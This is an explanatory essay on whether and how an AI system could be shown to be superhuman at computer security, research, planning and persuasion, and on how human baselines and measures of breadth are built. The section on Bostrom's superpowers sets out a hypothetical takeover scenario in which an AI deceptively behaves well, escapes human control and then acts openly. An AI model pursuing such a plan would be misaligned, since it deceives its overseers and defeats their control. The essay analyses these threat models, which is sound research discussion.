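# Superhuman AI across computer security, research, planning and persuasion: what the claim means and how it could be tested

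## What does the claim say, and where does it come from?

An AI system is superhuman at a kind of task when it does that kind of task better than a stated group of humans under stated conditions. Used without qualification, the word means better than the best human experts. Machines have been superhuman at single tasks for years. DeepMind's AlphaGo, which could only play Go, beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. The general-purpose systems of 2026 can do a much wider range of tasks. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), describes them as already superhuman in many respects, though not yet general enough to count as human-level overall.

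Some writers claim that a single AI system is, or soon will be, better than the best humans at all four of computer security, research and development, planning, and persuasion. Computer security here means finding, exploiting and repairing flaws in software and networks. Research and development means producing new science and technology, including better AI. Planning means choosing and revising a course of action toward a distant goal, often against opposition. Persuasion means changing what people believe or do. This is a weaker claim than superintelligence, which usually means a system far better than humans in virtually all areas of thought, because a system could have all four abilities and still be bad at other tasks, such as translating poetry.

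### Bostrom's six superpowers

The list of areas derives from chapter 6 of *Superintelligence* (2014), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Bostrom expected AI systems to differ widely in their skills, and he asked which skills would most help a system take control of the world. He named six and called them superpowers. The table takes the purpose of each superpower from *Superintelligence 8*, an online reading group's guide to the chapter, and adds the corresponding area from the list.

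| Superpower | What it would be for | Area |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | Raising the system's own intelligence | Research and development, on AI itself |
| Strategizing | Reaching distant goals and overcoming opposition | Planning |
| Social manipulation | Escaping human control, winning support, steering what people do | Persuasion |
| Hacking | Stealing hardware, money and infrastructure; escaping human control | Computer security |
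| Technology research | Creating military force, surveillance or space transport | Research and development |
| Economic productivity | Making money to spend on the takeover | None of its own |

The four areas match these powers only loosely. Research and development combines intelligence amplification and technology research, although a system that designs better training methods for AI may be no use at designing a drug or an aircraft. Economic productivity is missing, perhaps because a system with the other abilities could easily earn money. Two of the areas are also broader than the powers they replace, since computer security includes defence as well as attack, and persuasion includes honest argument as well as manipulation.

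The threshold has changed more than the list of areas. Bostrom reserved the word "superpower" for an ability that substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of global civilisation. For hacking, that would mean outdoing every security company, intelligence agency and criminal group put together. To meet the four-area claim, a system only has to beat the best human experts. Evidence that a system does so is therefore little or no evidence that it has a superpower in Bostrom's sense.

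Bostrom's choice of abilities makes sense only in light of the scenario he had in mind, in which an AI system uses these six powers. Researchers first build a system that helps to improve itself. The system comes to drive most of its own improvement and acquires whatever superpowers it still lacks (Bostrom thought that one of them could yield others). It then prepares in secret by forming a long-term plan, behaving well, and escaping human control if necessary. Finally, it acts openly.

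### Abilities that confer power

Joe Carlsmith, also a philosopher, kept Bostrom's idea but set a lower threshold in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, his 2021 report for the foundation Open Philanthropy. His argument concerns systems that meet three conditions. The first, "advanced capability", is that a system outperforms the best humans on some set of tasks that grant significant power in today's world when done at an advanced level. His examples include scientific research, engineering, persuasion, and strategy in business, war and politics. The system must also make and carry out plans to pursue objectives, and it must understand with reasonable accuracy the effects of gaining or keeping power over people.

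Carlsmith thus compares the system with the same humans as the four-area claim does, but he requires less breadth. Because he specifies only "some set of tasks", a system that is outstanding at research but poor at persuasion could meet his standard, though not the four-area claim's, provided that research alone would give it significant power.

In Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, gave his own version of Bostrom's list: the system does its own research on better AI, hacks into software across the world, manipulates human psychology, generates vast wealth, makes better plans than humans could imagine, and develops weapons that can overpower human militaries. But Karnofsky argued that the danger does not depend on such superior abilities. He estimated that if a company trained one system able to do whatever a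 human can do when working remotely from a computer, the computing power used for training could then run several hundred million copies for about a year each. That is over a thousand times the staff of Intel or Google, and roughly 5 to 10 per cent of the world's working-age population. If the copies coordinated against humanity, he thought, their numbers and resources could make up for the lack of superior ability. These figures are illustrative estimates from a model of training and running costs in which the system arrives around 2036.

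All three writers chose abilities for what someone could gain with them, not to represent human thought as a whole. A representative sample would include memory, vocabulary, spatial reasoning and much else that is missing from the four areas. So a model could fail a child's spatial puzzle without disproving the four-area claim. Even if the claim were proved, we still wouldn't know how the system compares with humans in everything outside those areas.

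The computer scientist Ernest Davis questioned whether ability brings power at all in a review of Bostrom's book, which *Superintelligence 8* quotes. Bostrom had attributed human dominance over other animals to a comparatively small increase in brain size and complexity. Davis replied that a much larger increase had come before humans appeared, with no such effect on power. Bostrom imagined a supercomputer that is to a human as a human is to a mouse, and Davis asked what would follow if it were instead as an elephant is to a mouse. The objection has some force against an argument from intelligence in general, but less against a claim about hacking, research, strategy and persuasion, because people already use those skills to get money, access and influence. Still, if Davis is right to doubt that superior ability must bring power, or Karnofsky is right that power could come without it, then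 knowing whether the four-area claim is true of a system will not by itself settle how dangerous that system is.

### Five parts that can fail separately

More precisely, the claim is that a single system does the work in all four areas better than a given group of humans, by a given margin, under given conditions. Five parts of this claim need to be specified, and whether it is true can depend on how they are specified.

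Evidence about an area comes from tasks, which are single pieces of work with a way of scoring them, such as attacking a program with a hidden flaw and checking whether the attack works. An area contains indefinitely many tasks, so someone has to choose which to use, and that choice can decide the result. The claim is also demanding because it covers every one of the four areas. Someone who is 80 per cent sure of each area, and treats the four as independent, should be only about 41 per cent sure of all four (0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41). The abilities probably rise together to some extent, which would raise that figure, but it could not exceed 80 per cent.

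**Which humans.** The group might be typical adults, working professionals, the best individual experts, a team of experts, or an entire profession. A system that changes more minds than a randomly chosen adult has cleared a low bar, and a headline that calls it "better than humans at persuasion" hides how low. (Some writers place a system at a percentile of skilled adults instead of naming a group.)

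The claim's meaning depends partly on how far the system outperforms experts. A narrow lead may disappear once the experts get another day or a better tool, while a wide one is harder to attribute to such limits. The system may produce better work, or equal work faster or more cheaply, and having one of these advantages doesn't mean it has the others.

The claim that one system beats the experts in every area is easy to confuse with the weaker claim that every area has some system that beats them. Suppose one company's model beats the experts in security and research but loses to them in persuasion, while a rival's model does the reverse. The weaker claim may then be true even though the stronger one is false. Results from different systems support only the weaker claim. The stronger one requires a single system's capability profile, which lists its results area by area before anyone combines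 them into one number.

The term "one system" is ambiguous because testers rarely run a model, the trained program itself, on its own. They put it inside a harness, the software that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts during a test. If they build one harness for security and another for persuasion, they have tested one model in two systems, and the results don't establish that a single system has both abilities.

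Most comparisons between systems rest on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Their main advantage is that every system faces the same work. Outside a benchmark, defenders notice an intrusion and respond, voters stop listening, and laboratory equipment breaks. A system could therefore beat the experts on a benchmark and lose to them in practice. The opposite can also happen if the testers used a poor harness, the software that runs the model and connects it to tools, and a user builds a better one.

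### What would count as superintelligence

The standard definitions of superintelligence require more than the four abilities, although people sometimes use the word for a system that has them. The definitions also differ from one another. The mathematician I. J. Good gave the oldest in 1965, for what he called an "ultraintelligent machine", and Bostrom gave another in 2014. Arbital's *Superintelligent*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, offers a graded definition, and Genewein and colleagues give the most demanding one.

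| Definition | Compared with | Across what | By how much |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Any human, "however clever" | All intellectual activities | Far better |
| Bostrom | Humans | Virtually all domains of interest | Greatly better |
| Arbital | All humans | All cognitive domains | Better by a significant margin, or optimal |
| Genewein and colleagues | Large groups of human experts | Virtually all tasks and domains of human activity | Reliably better, and faster by a factor of ten or so |

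*Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* argues that Bostrom's wording rests on an unsettled idea of intelligence because he moves between three conceptions of it. These include the ability to do most of the cognitive tasks that humans can do and a quantity measurable along a single dimension. A claim about four named areas avoids some of this trouble because it requires a result in each area rather than a single measure of intelligence.

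The Arbital entry grades AI systems on one domain at a time. A subhuman system does worse than most humans. A par-human system performs about as well as most humans, better in some places and worse in others. A weakly superhuman system is better than all humans most of the time, and better than most humans all of the time. A strongly superhuman system beats all humans by a significant margin. The top grade, optimal, means that nobody could do better. It is included because some problems have a ceiling, and a system that only ties with experts on such a task has not failed. For example, a human who plays tic-tac-toe perfectly never loses, so no machine can beat them. Security has similar ceilings, because an attacker cannot exploit a flaw that does not exist.

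On this scale, the four-area claim requires a system to be roughly weakly superhuman in each area. A superintelligence must be strongly superhuman or optimal in every domain. Arbital adds a condition beyond winning on average: a human observer should not be able to think of a plan that would serve the system's goals better than the one it chose.

Genewein and colleagues set a higher bar by comparing AI with organisations instead of individuals. One AI system may run as millions of copies at once, and they wanted a bar high enough that nobody would have to decide whether such a collection counts as an individual. They use AGI, artificial general intelligence, for a system at about the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. A superintelligence would reliably outperform, on virtually any problem, tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spent ten years on that problem alone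 with the technology of 2010. Such a group would be about the size of a whole research field or a large corporation. They fix the date because human ability grows with human tools, and a group free to use any technology could first build a superintelligence and then give it the problem.

By this standard, a system that beat the best individual experts in all four areas would still fall well short, because it would be too narrow and would have outperformed only individuals. Genewein and colleagues also expect real systems to be "jagged", above human level on some tasks and below it on others, which is a good reason to look at each capability separately before any average. Nobody can assemble ten thousand experts for ten years as a comparison group, so a judgement that a system meets their definition would have to rest on inference. Bostrom's comparison with the rest of civilisation has the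 same weakness. The best individual experts, however, can attempt the same tasks as the system.

### "Super Intelligence" in US government documents

The word "superintelligence" acquired a second, quite different use in September 2026. On 29 September, President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14434, "Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence", which requires federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" and "AI" in correspondence, websites, reports and other non-statutory documents. A week earlier, he told the UN General Assembly that the word "artificial" makes the technology "sound fake", according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*. Croxton (2026), in *'Super Intelligence'*, an explainer for the magazine Defense One, called the move an attempt to rebrand AI with an existing term of art.

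Section 3 of the order, which appears in full in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'*, gives "Super Intelligence" the meaning that "artificial intelligence" already has in title 15 of the United States Code. Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'* explains that the term means a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions affecting real or virtual environments, for objectives that humans have set. An ordinary spam filter fits this definition, so when an agency reports that it uses Super Intelligence, readers can't tell from the term how capable the system is.

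The order does open with praise for the technology, and Trump describes today's systems as the start of "a new era of Super Intelligence". But the passage doesn't compare any system with any group of humans on any task. It could acquire legal weight later, because Trump gave his science and technology adviser 60 days, until 28 November, to send him draft legislation with a definition that reflects those systems' capabilities. The law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) pointed out in early November that only Congress can change the statutory definition, and that the order leaves open whether the draft will become public. By 4 December there was no sign in the news that anyone had published the draft, though the adviser may have delivered it privately or late.

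The phrase is also spreading. On the day of the order, Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord deals with controls and audits for the most advanced AI models, and it can cover a company that hasn't built anything superhuman. After the November midterm elections, Trump announced that the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates what listed companies tell investors, would soon make the term mandatory. Neither the White House nor the commission immediately gave details. The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026) reported that a binding rule would probably need a formal rulemaking process and could face a First Amendment challenge. If the rule took effect, a company could have to report income from products as ordinary as spam filters as income from super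 intelligence.

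## Superhuman compared with whom, and under what conditions?

Calling an AI system superhuman in these four areas means that it outperforms the best human experts. Testers can rarely recruit the best experts, so they compare the system with the people they can recruit, under a time limit and rules that the testers set. The choice of people, time limit and rules can determine whether the system outperforms the humans in the test.

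### Which humans

The least demanding standard is the ordinary adult. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, who get the same instructions and tools as the AI. This sample makes sense for judging whether a system has the normal range of human abilities, but it would be almost useless for computer security. Most adults cannot attack a program at all, so a system that found a single flaw would beat the typical person.

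Working professionals are a more meaningful standard, and the best individual professional is a higher one. Teams and organisations are harder to place because a group can do better or worse than its best member. Genewein and colleagues compare superintelligence with large groups of experts, and avoid this problem by using the best result the group could achieve, whether through one outstanding individual or a team of the ideal size.

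People who use AI are the most awkward comparison group. If they are allowed to use the system being tested, they can submit its answer unchanged and tie with it, so the system wins only when they replace its answer with a worse one. A more informative test is whether they improve on what the system does alone. Genewein and colleagues considered defining superintelligence this way, as a system that performs virtually the same with or without help from a large group of humans. They decided against it, partly because people might wrongly conclude that such a system would not need humans.

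### Why ten experts cannot stand for the best

Suppose skill at some task follows a normal distribution, or bell curve, across a profession of a million people, and testers pick a sample at random. The best person in a larger sample will usually be more skilled, but their skill rises slowly with sample size. The table gives the best person's average skill in standard deviations, the usual measure of how widely skill varies.

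| People picked | Average skill of the best one, in standard deviations above the mean | Members of the profession above that level |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 286,000 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 62,000 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 6,100 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 600 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | Fewer than one |

If a system's skill is two standard deviations above the mean, about 23,000 members of the profession are better than it. A random group of ten still has a 79 per cent chance of including none of them, in which case the testers could truthfully report that the system beat every expert they recruited.

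In practice, testers don't pick people at random. *TasteVal* (2026), a benchmark for judgement in designing and interpreting experiments, used 24 people who had research experience directly related to their tasks and had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. The average member of such a group is probably well above the average of the profession. But the same arithmetic applies within the group. At least two people attempted each task, and the best attempt became the baseline. If only two people attempted a task, the baseline would on average be about half a standard deviation above the mean for researchers of their kind, far below the best of them.

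The bell curve is also an assumption. If talent has a longer tail, with more extreme outliers than the curve predicts, the best person in a small sample falls even further short of the best in the world. Open competitions avoid this problem because their winners emerge from a large population. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue played Garry Kasparov, the reigning world champion, so the comparison didn't depend on how many chess players its developers had recruited.

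### Pay, tools and the number of attempts

The best-documented mistakes in human baselines come from older tests of language understanding. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2023) examined benchmarks on which AI systems had overtaken humans. On SuperGLUE, a set of ten language tasks, the human baseline had fallen to eighth place, and the leading systems beat it on six tasks.

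On almost all of these tasks, the systems answered every question while the humans answered only a sample, which for one task was 3 per cent of the total. Human participants' pay ranged from $3.60 to $23.75 an hour and was not reported for one task. Some human scores were averages of individuals' scores and others came from a majority vote, so "human performance" could mean an individual's performance on one task and a group's on another.

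The answer keys contained errors too. One question asked what causes changes in an object's motion, and its key accepted "mass of the object" but rejected "the object's mass". A system trained on many similar items can learn a key's quirks, while a careful human reader loses the point. Declerck and colleagues concluded that these scores provided no real evidence of superhuman ability, and no evidence that humans were still better. They recommended training the human participants, paying them well, and publishing each person's answers so that others could calculate the top performers' scores.

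AI systems have advanced so far since then that those scores are only of historical interest. Some testers have also become much more careful about how they set up the human comparison. *TasteVal* paid each expert to read about the field for 4 to 16 hours before starting. The experts then had the same computing budget and time limit as the AI systems, and the same AI model to write their code, but they could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results. A system that wins under these rules might not beat the same experts in their normal work, where they can ask an AI model for ideas.

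Equal time doesn't remove every difference, because an AI system can do far more work in an hour than a person can. Experimenters can slow the AI down to compensate, as they did in one contest with human debaters. More time can also change who wins, as it did in 2024 on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks (the section on research and development has the details and later results).

The number of attempts can matter just as much. Suppose a system solves a problem in 20 per cent of its runs, and a human expert solves it half the time. If the system gets ten independent runs and the expert gets one, the system has an 89 per cent chance of at least one success (1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89). Whether this comparison is fair depends on the task. An attacker can often try an exploit repeatedly and see at once when it works, so a high chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts is a real ability. But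 a negotiator who offends the other side on the first attempt may not get another.

Comparing a system's best run with a human's average one has the same effect even when nobody counts successes. The best of ten runs will be about 1.5 standard deviations above the system's average, for the reason given in the table. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological abilities, is meant to expose such mismatches by asking developers to state how many people took part, their qualifications, how the testers recruited them and what resources they had. Developers must also explain their choice if they summarise the human results by anything other than the mean or the measure they used for the model. These rules help readers recognise a weak baseline, though they don't improve it.

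### Faster, cheaper or better

*Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's guide to a chapter of Bostrom's book, summarises his three forms of superintelligence, which outperform people in different ways. A speed superintelligence does what a human can do, but faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that humans can't do in practice, much as other animals can't do human work. The guide compares these to a baker improving by baking a cake faster, baking more cakes or baking better ones.

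How much speed or numbers help depends on whether the work can be divided. In the guide's example of looking up a fact on the internet, someone who works at ten times normal speed finds it in a tenth of the time, but ten people searching side by side are only a bit faster than one. Checking a million files for security flaws divides well, as does convincing a million voters, but convincing one hesitant voter does not.

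Bostrom thought that any of the three forms could eventually produce the other two. For instance, a very fast system could use its extra time to design a better one. But speed helps less when the work requires experiments on organisms, economies or societies. Genewein and colleagues point out that these run in real time, and that an experiment can't be hurried unless a simulation is accurate enough to replace it. A system that thinks a thousand times faster than a pharmacologist would still have to wait for patients to respond to a drug.

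Adding people may also help less than it seems to. In the discussion under *Superintelligence 5*, one commenter estimated that significant advances per scientist fell by three to four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000, while the number of scientists rose by about as much. He blamed the difficulty of organising science and absorbing its results. Others replied that earlier scientists had made the easy discoveries first. The estimates are informal, but the disagreement matters for any comparison with an organisation. If the commenter's explanation is right, ten thousand experts may be only slightly harder to beat than one thousand, and millions of copies of an AI system may add less than their number suggests.

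Claims about cost go out of date fastest. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that the price of reaching a fixed benchmark score has fallen five- to tenfold a year since 2023. A system that costs twice as much as an expert today could therefore cost less than half as much as the expert a year from now, without getting any better at the work. A low price does improve results where checking is easy, since the user can pay for a hundred attempts and keep the one that works.

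### Is there room above the best humans?

In some fields, even a perfect system might beat the best humans by very little. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, that this is true of several of the fields people worry about. They accept that machines dramatically outperform people at chess, where a human partner can hardly do better than defer to the machine. They attribute this to speed, which they consider irrelevant to most real work. Elsewhere, they think human performance is already close to the limit and much of the remaining error is irreducible because the events themselves are partly random.

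In forecasting, for example, chance limits how far an AI system can outperform a person. One common measure, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the probability a forecaster gave and the outcome, which is 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If an event has a true chance *p* and the forecaster says *f*, the expected score is *p*(1 − *p*) + (*f* − *p*)². Skill can reduce the second term to zero but can't reduce the first. When the true chance is 70 per cent, a perfect forecaster has an expected score of 0.21, and someone who says 60 per cent has an expected score of 0.22. No AI system could beat that person by more than 0.01 on average.

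On this basis, Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly when the humans work in teams with simple automated tools. They made the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own self-interest. They admit that both predictions need sharpening, since it is unclear how much to allow for minor human failings such as poor calibration (giving probabilities that are consistently too high or too low) and limited patience.

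Their critics mostly accept that a limit exists but ask why it should be where humans happen to be. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by a group of AI forecasters at the AI Futures Project, argues that there is no single human level. The most skilled person in a village of 100 will lose to the most skilled in a city of a million, who will lose to the most skilled in the world. Methods also improve. The paper suggests that an observer in 1980 would have placed the limit of forecasting at the level of professional pundits, but the psychologist Philip Tetlock later identified "superforecasters", people with exceptional records who did better. It adds that evolution never selected humans for estimating probabilities accurately.

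This reply is a strong argument against the idea that today's best performance must be the best possible, but a weaker one about how much room for improvement is left, because large differences in skill can produce tiny differences in score near a limit. The AI Futures Project itself calls forecasting a well-chosen example and expects perhaps only a little improvement in it.

An event's "true chance" depends on what information is considered. An event may have a 70 per cent chance given what is in the newspapers and a 95 per cent chance given a party's private polling as well. A forecaster with both would expect a Brier score of about 0.05 instead of 0.21. So part of the error that looks irreducible comes from missing information, and an AI system that reads far more than any person could remove some of it. Superforecasters seem to have done something similar. A 2015 study by Barbara Mellers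 and colleagues, described in Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, found that they could judge events 300 days away as reliably as regular forecasters judged events 60 days away.

Narayanan and Kapoor also claim that AI cannot usefully be called more intelligent than the people who use it. *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply, objects that this is roughly true by construction, because any improvement in the AI also counts as an improvement in the people who use it. The objection is right about how AI ranks against its users, but whether people still add anything to the AI is a factual question whose answer can change. For years after Deep Blue's victory, Kasparov argued that a human and a computer together would beat the strongest computer alone. According to *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, the human partner had become useless by about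 2013.

### How the two predictions are doing

AI forecasters have quickly caught up with professionals. The forecasting platform Metaculus regularly compares a team of professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI bots. The bots trailed by 20.03 points per question in the second quarter of 2025, 1.25 in spring 2026 and 0.26 in summer 2026 (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). The latest gap is too small, relative to the variation between questions, to show which side is better (p = 0.935).

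The result changes with the comparison group. Four of the ten professionals individually beat every bot that summer. In the summer Metaculus Cup, which had hundreds of entrants, an AI finished first for the first time. The Forecasting Research Institute announced in July that AI had probably reached parity with superforecasters on the institute's own benchmark. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) explains that parity here meant the two were statistically indistinguishable. De Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, had written a year earlier that the best language models could not compete with the best human forecasters.

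*AI Is Not Normal Technology* describes both predictions as already being falsified, which goes too far for forecasting. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained teams. A tie is consistent with that, but it is also what we'd see if AI were about to overtake them. If the bots stay level for several more years while AI models improve at other work, the case for a ceiling near human level will be much stronger. A lasting lead over professional teams on geopolitical questions would refute the prediction.

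Some evidence from business suggests that human performance can be a poor guide to what is predictable. *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026) concerns A/B tests, in which a company shows two versions of a page to different users to see which works better. Experts who tried to predict the winners were right 48.5 per cent of the time, no better than a coin toss, and a majority vote of 15 experts did no better. An AI system that could decline to answer did somewhat better than chance on the half of cases it accepted. The experts couldn't decline, but that option probably wouldn't have helped them, since they were right only 49.3 per cent of the time even when highly confident. The size of the AI's advantage is uncertain, with a confidence interval that runs from barely above chance to moderately good.

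The persuasion prediction has been tested less thoroughly. *AI Is Not Normal Technology* cites a study in which GPT-4, given personal information about its opponents, was more persuasive than humans in most one-on-one debates. But participants lose nothing by changing their minds in a debate. Narayanan and Kapoor had already raised this objection to an earlier set of experiments, where participants could lose at most a £20 bonus, which went to charity. The reply also mentions suicides linked to conversations with chatbots, but those cases can't show whether a skilled human manipulator would have had more or less influence. A direct test would have to measure how often people accept a substantial loss, and researchers cannot ethically talk participants into seriously harming themselves.

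## How is the breadth of a system's abilities measured?

Breadth is the number of different kinds of task that a system does at or above a given level. To measure it, researchers need a list of the kinds of task, a required level for each, and usually a rule for combining the results. They disagree about all of these, partly because some want to compare AI with the human mind, some with the labour market, and a few with a mathematical ideal that makes no reference to humans.

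### Levels and breadth on one grid

"Levels of AGI", a 2024 paper by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, classifies AI systems by generality and performance. It separates narrow systems, built for a limited set of tasks, from general ones that can handle a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. At the Emerging level of performance, a system is about as good as an unskilled human. A Competent system reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an Expert one the 90th, and a Virtuoso one the 99th. A Superhuman system outperforms all humans.

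*Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024), which reproduces part of the grid, lists Deep Blue and AlphaGo as narrow Virtuoso systems. The narrow Superhuman systems include AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and the chess program Stockfish. Deep Blue and AlphaGo both beat champions, but each lost a game in its match, which is consistent with placing them below the top row. The general Superhuman cell, which Morris and colleagues label "artificial superintelligence", was empty in 2024. Two years later, Genewein and colleagues still thought that current systems lacked the generality to count as Competent in the general column.

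The four-area claim fits neither column well. A system that beat the best experts at security, research, planning and persuasion would be far too broad to call narrow, yet it might fail at most other things. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, call the grid a valuable starting point but object that generality comes in degrees. They propose six:

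| Degree | What the system can do |
|---|---|
| G.0 | No task in any domain |
| G.1 | One specific task, such as a single game |
| G.2 | A closely related set of tasks, such as board games |
| G.3 | Tasks in several domains that need different cognitive abilities |
| G.4 | Tasks in the majority of human cognitive domains |
| G.5 | The entire suite of human cognitive tasks |

They put AlphaGo at G.1 and GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, at G.3. A system that was superhuman in the four areas and useless elsewhere would also be at G.3, even though GPT-3.5 was superhuman in none of them. A degree of generality is therefore informative only together with a level of performance. The step from G.3 to G.4 also depends on how people count domains. Two people could look at the same results and disagree about whether the system has mastered a majority of domains if one treats law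 as a single domain and the other divides it into contract, criminal and tax law.

### Tests borrowed from psychology

Researchers can avoid an arbitrary list of domains by taking the list from research on human intelligence. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI whose thinking is at least as wide-ranging and as skilled as a well-educated adult's. It lists ten broad abilities, each worth 10 per cent of the total score. The list comes from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human abilities that psychologists built over a century by studying which test scores rise and fall together. An AI earns its score by passing tasks adapted from the tests psychologists give to people.

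| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total (per cent)** | **27** | **57** |

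GPT-5's abilities are uneven, with full marks for mathematics and none for storing new information over the long term. The total score doesn't show that gap, and it depends on how the abilities are weighted. If memory storage counted for 20 per cent and the other nine abilities shared the rest equally, GPT-5 would score 51 per cent. If memory storage were left out, it would score 63 per cent. Hendrycks and colleagues weighted the ten abilities equally to give priority to breadth, which is reasonable, but no experiment could show that they matter equally.

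Several newer generations of models have replaced GPT-5, so the scores are most useful as an illustration of the method. Even a score of 100 per cent would not show that a system could beat a single expert in any of the four areas, because the scale stops at the level of a well-educated adult. A system that solves research problems in mathematics gets the same 10 points as one that has only mastered arithmetic, algebra, geometry, probability and calculus. The list of abilities includes planning only as a part of reasoning, and it omits computer security and persuasion.

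DeepMind's 2026 framework, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, also lists ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowledge and control of one's own thinking) and executive functions, which include planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the basic ones. Testers would handle the results differently, recording for each faculty what percentage of a large sample of adults the system outperforms. An independent party should check the tasks, which should be kept private so that no system has trained on the answers.

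The framework's two high standards are scoring above the human median on all ten faculties and reaching the 99th percentile on all ten. Few people would meet even the first. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median on all ten. Human abilities tend to go together, but if scores followed a bell curve and every pair of faculties had a correlation of 0.5, still only one person in 11 would qualify. Because the framework doesn't average the ten results, one weak faculty can make an AI system fail the first standard even if the system is better overall than most people.

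The framework is still a plan, and the profiles in the paper describe hypothetical systems. The paper also reports large gaps in the available tests for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. Percentiles have the same weakness as the 10-point cap, because a system that outperforms everyone in the sample gets the same score whether it does so by a little or a lot. The paper acknowledges that no practical sample is likely to capture the full range of human ability.

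Testers using either approach have to decide how to handle tools. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* recommends testing the whole system, including its built-in tools, because companies often don't disclose how the parts work and users never interact with the model alone. But a tool can change what a test measures. If a system can search the internet during a history quiz, the quiz measures search instead of memory. Similarly, a harness that keeps notes between sessions could partly make up for a model's failure to store new information. Whether an ability comes from the model or its tools matters little to people who only want the work done, as employers usually do.

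### Samples of paid work

Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately exclude economic value, which two tests from autumn 2025 address. OpenAI's GDPval consists of tasks from 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to US economic output. Experienced professionals based the tasks on their own work, and other professionals compared the AI's results with a human expert's without knowing which was which. The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, consists of 240 freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video production and game development. Human evaluators judged whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least as good as the freelancer's.

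At launch, the best model on GDPval matched or beat the professional in just under half of the comparisons. The best system on the Remote Labor Index completed 2.5 per cent of the projects. Models have since improved a great deal, so neither figure describes AI in late 2026, but the contrast is still instructive because both tests were presented as samples of real work.

One likely reason for the difference is that the freelance projects were longer, taking several days on average, while GDPval's tasks took professionals about a day. Suppose a system does any single step of a project acceptably 80 per cent of the time, and one bad step ruins the whole project. It will complete 11 per cent of ten-step projects (0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11). The system would therefore look much more capable in a test of single steps than in a test of whole projects.

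The kinds of work also differ. Many of the freelance projects end in a three-dimensional model, an animation or an audio track. A system trained mainly on text may be unable to check these for mistakes. GDPval contains more documents, spreadsheets and presentations, which such systems handle well. Each result may be accurate for its own sample, but neither estimates how much paid work AI can do, because neither set of tasks is a random sample of all paid work.

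Workplace tests would be better evidence for the four-area claim than a memory test, since the claim is about doing work. But their designers chose occupations and freelance jobs, hardly any of which consist of breaking into a defended network or changing a hostile voter's mind. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* treats workplace and cognitive tests as complementary. Workplace tests help predict economic effects, while cognitive tests may explain why a system fails.

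### A sum over every possible environment

The most ambitious approach is to include every task there could be. In 2007, the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter defined the intelligence of an agent π as

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−*K*(μ)) · *V*(π, μ)

where the sum runs over all computable environments μ. An environment here is anything a computer program could simulate that responds to the agent's actions and gives it rewards, from noughts and crosses to a stock market. *V*(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, scaled so that it never exceeds 1. *K*(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it.

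The factor 2^(−*K*(μ)) gives simple environments more weight. An environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that takes 20 bits has a weight of about one in a million. Some weighting of this kind is necessary, because an infinite sum with equal weights would have no finite value. But it also gives any particular realistic task almost no effect on the score. A simulation of a company's network and its security staff might take billions of bits to describe, so an agent could be very bad at defending that network and still get almost the same score.

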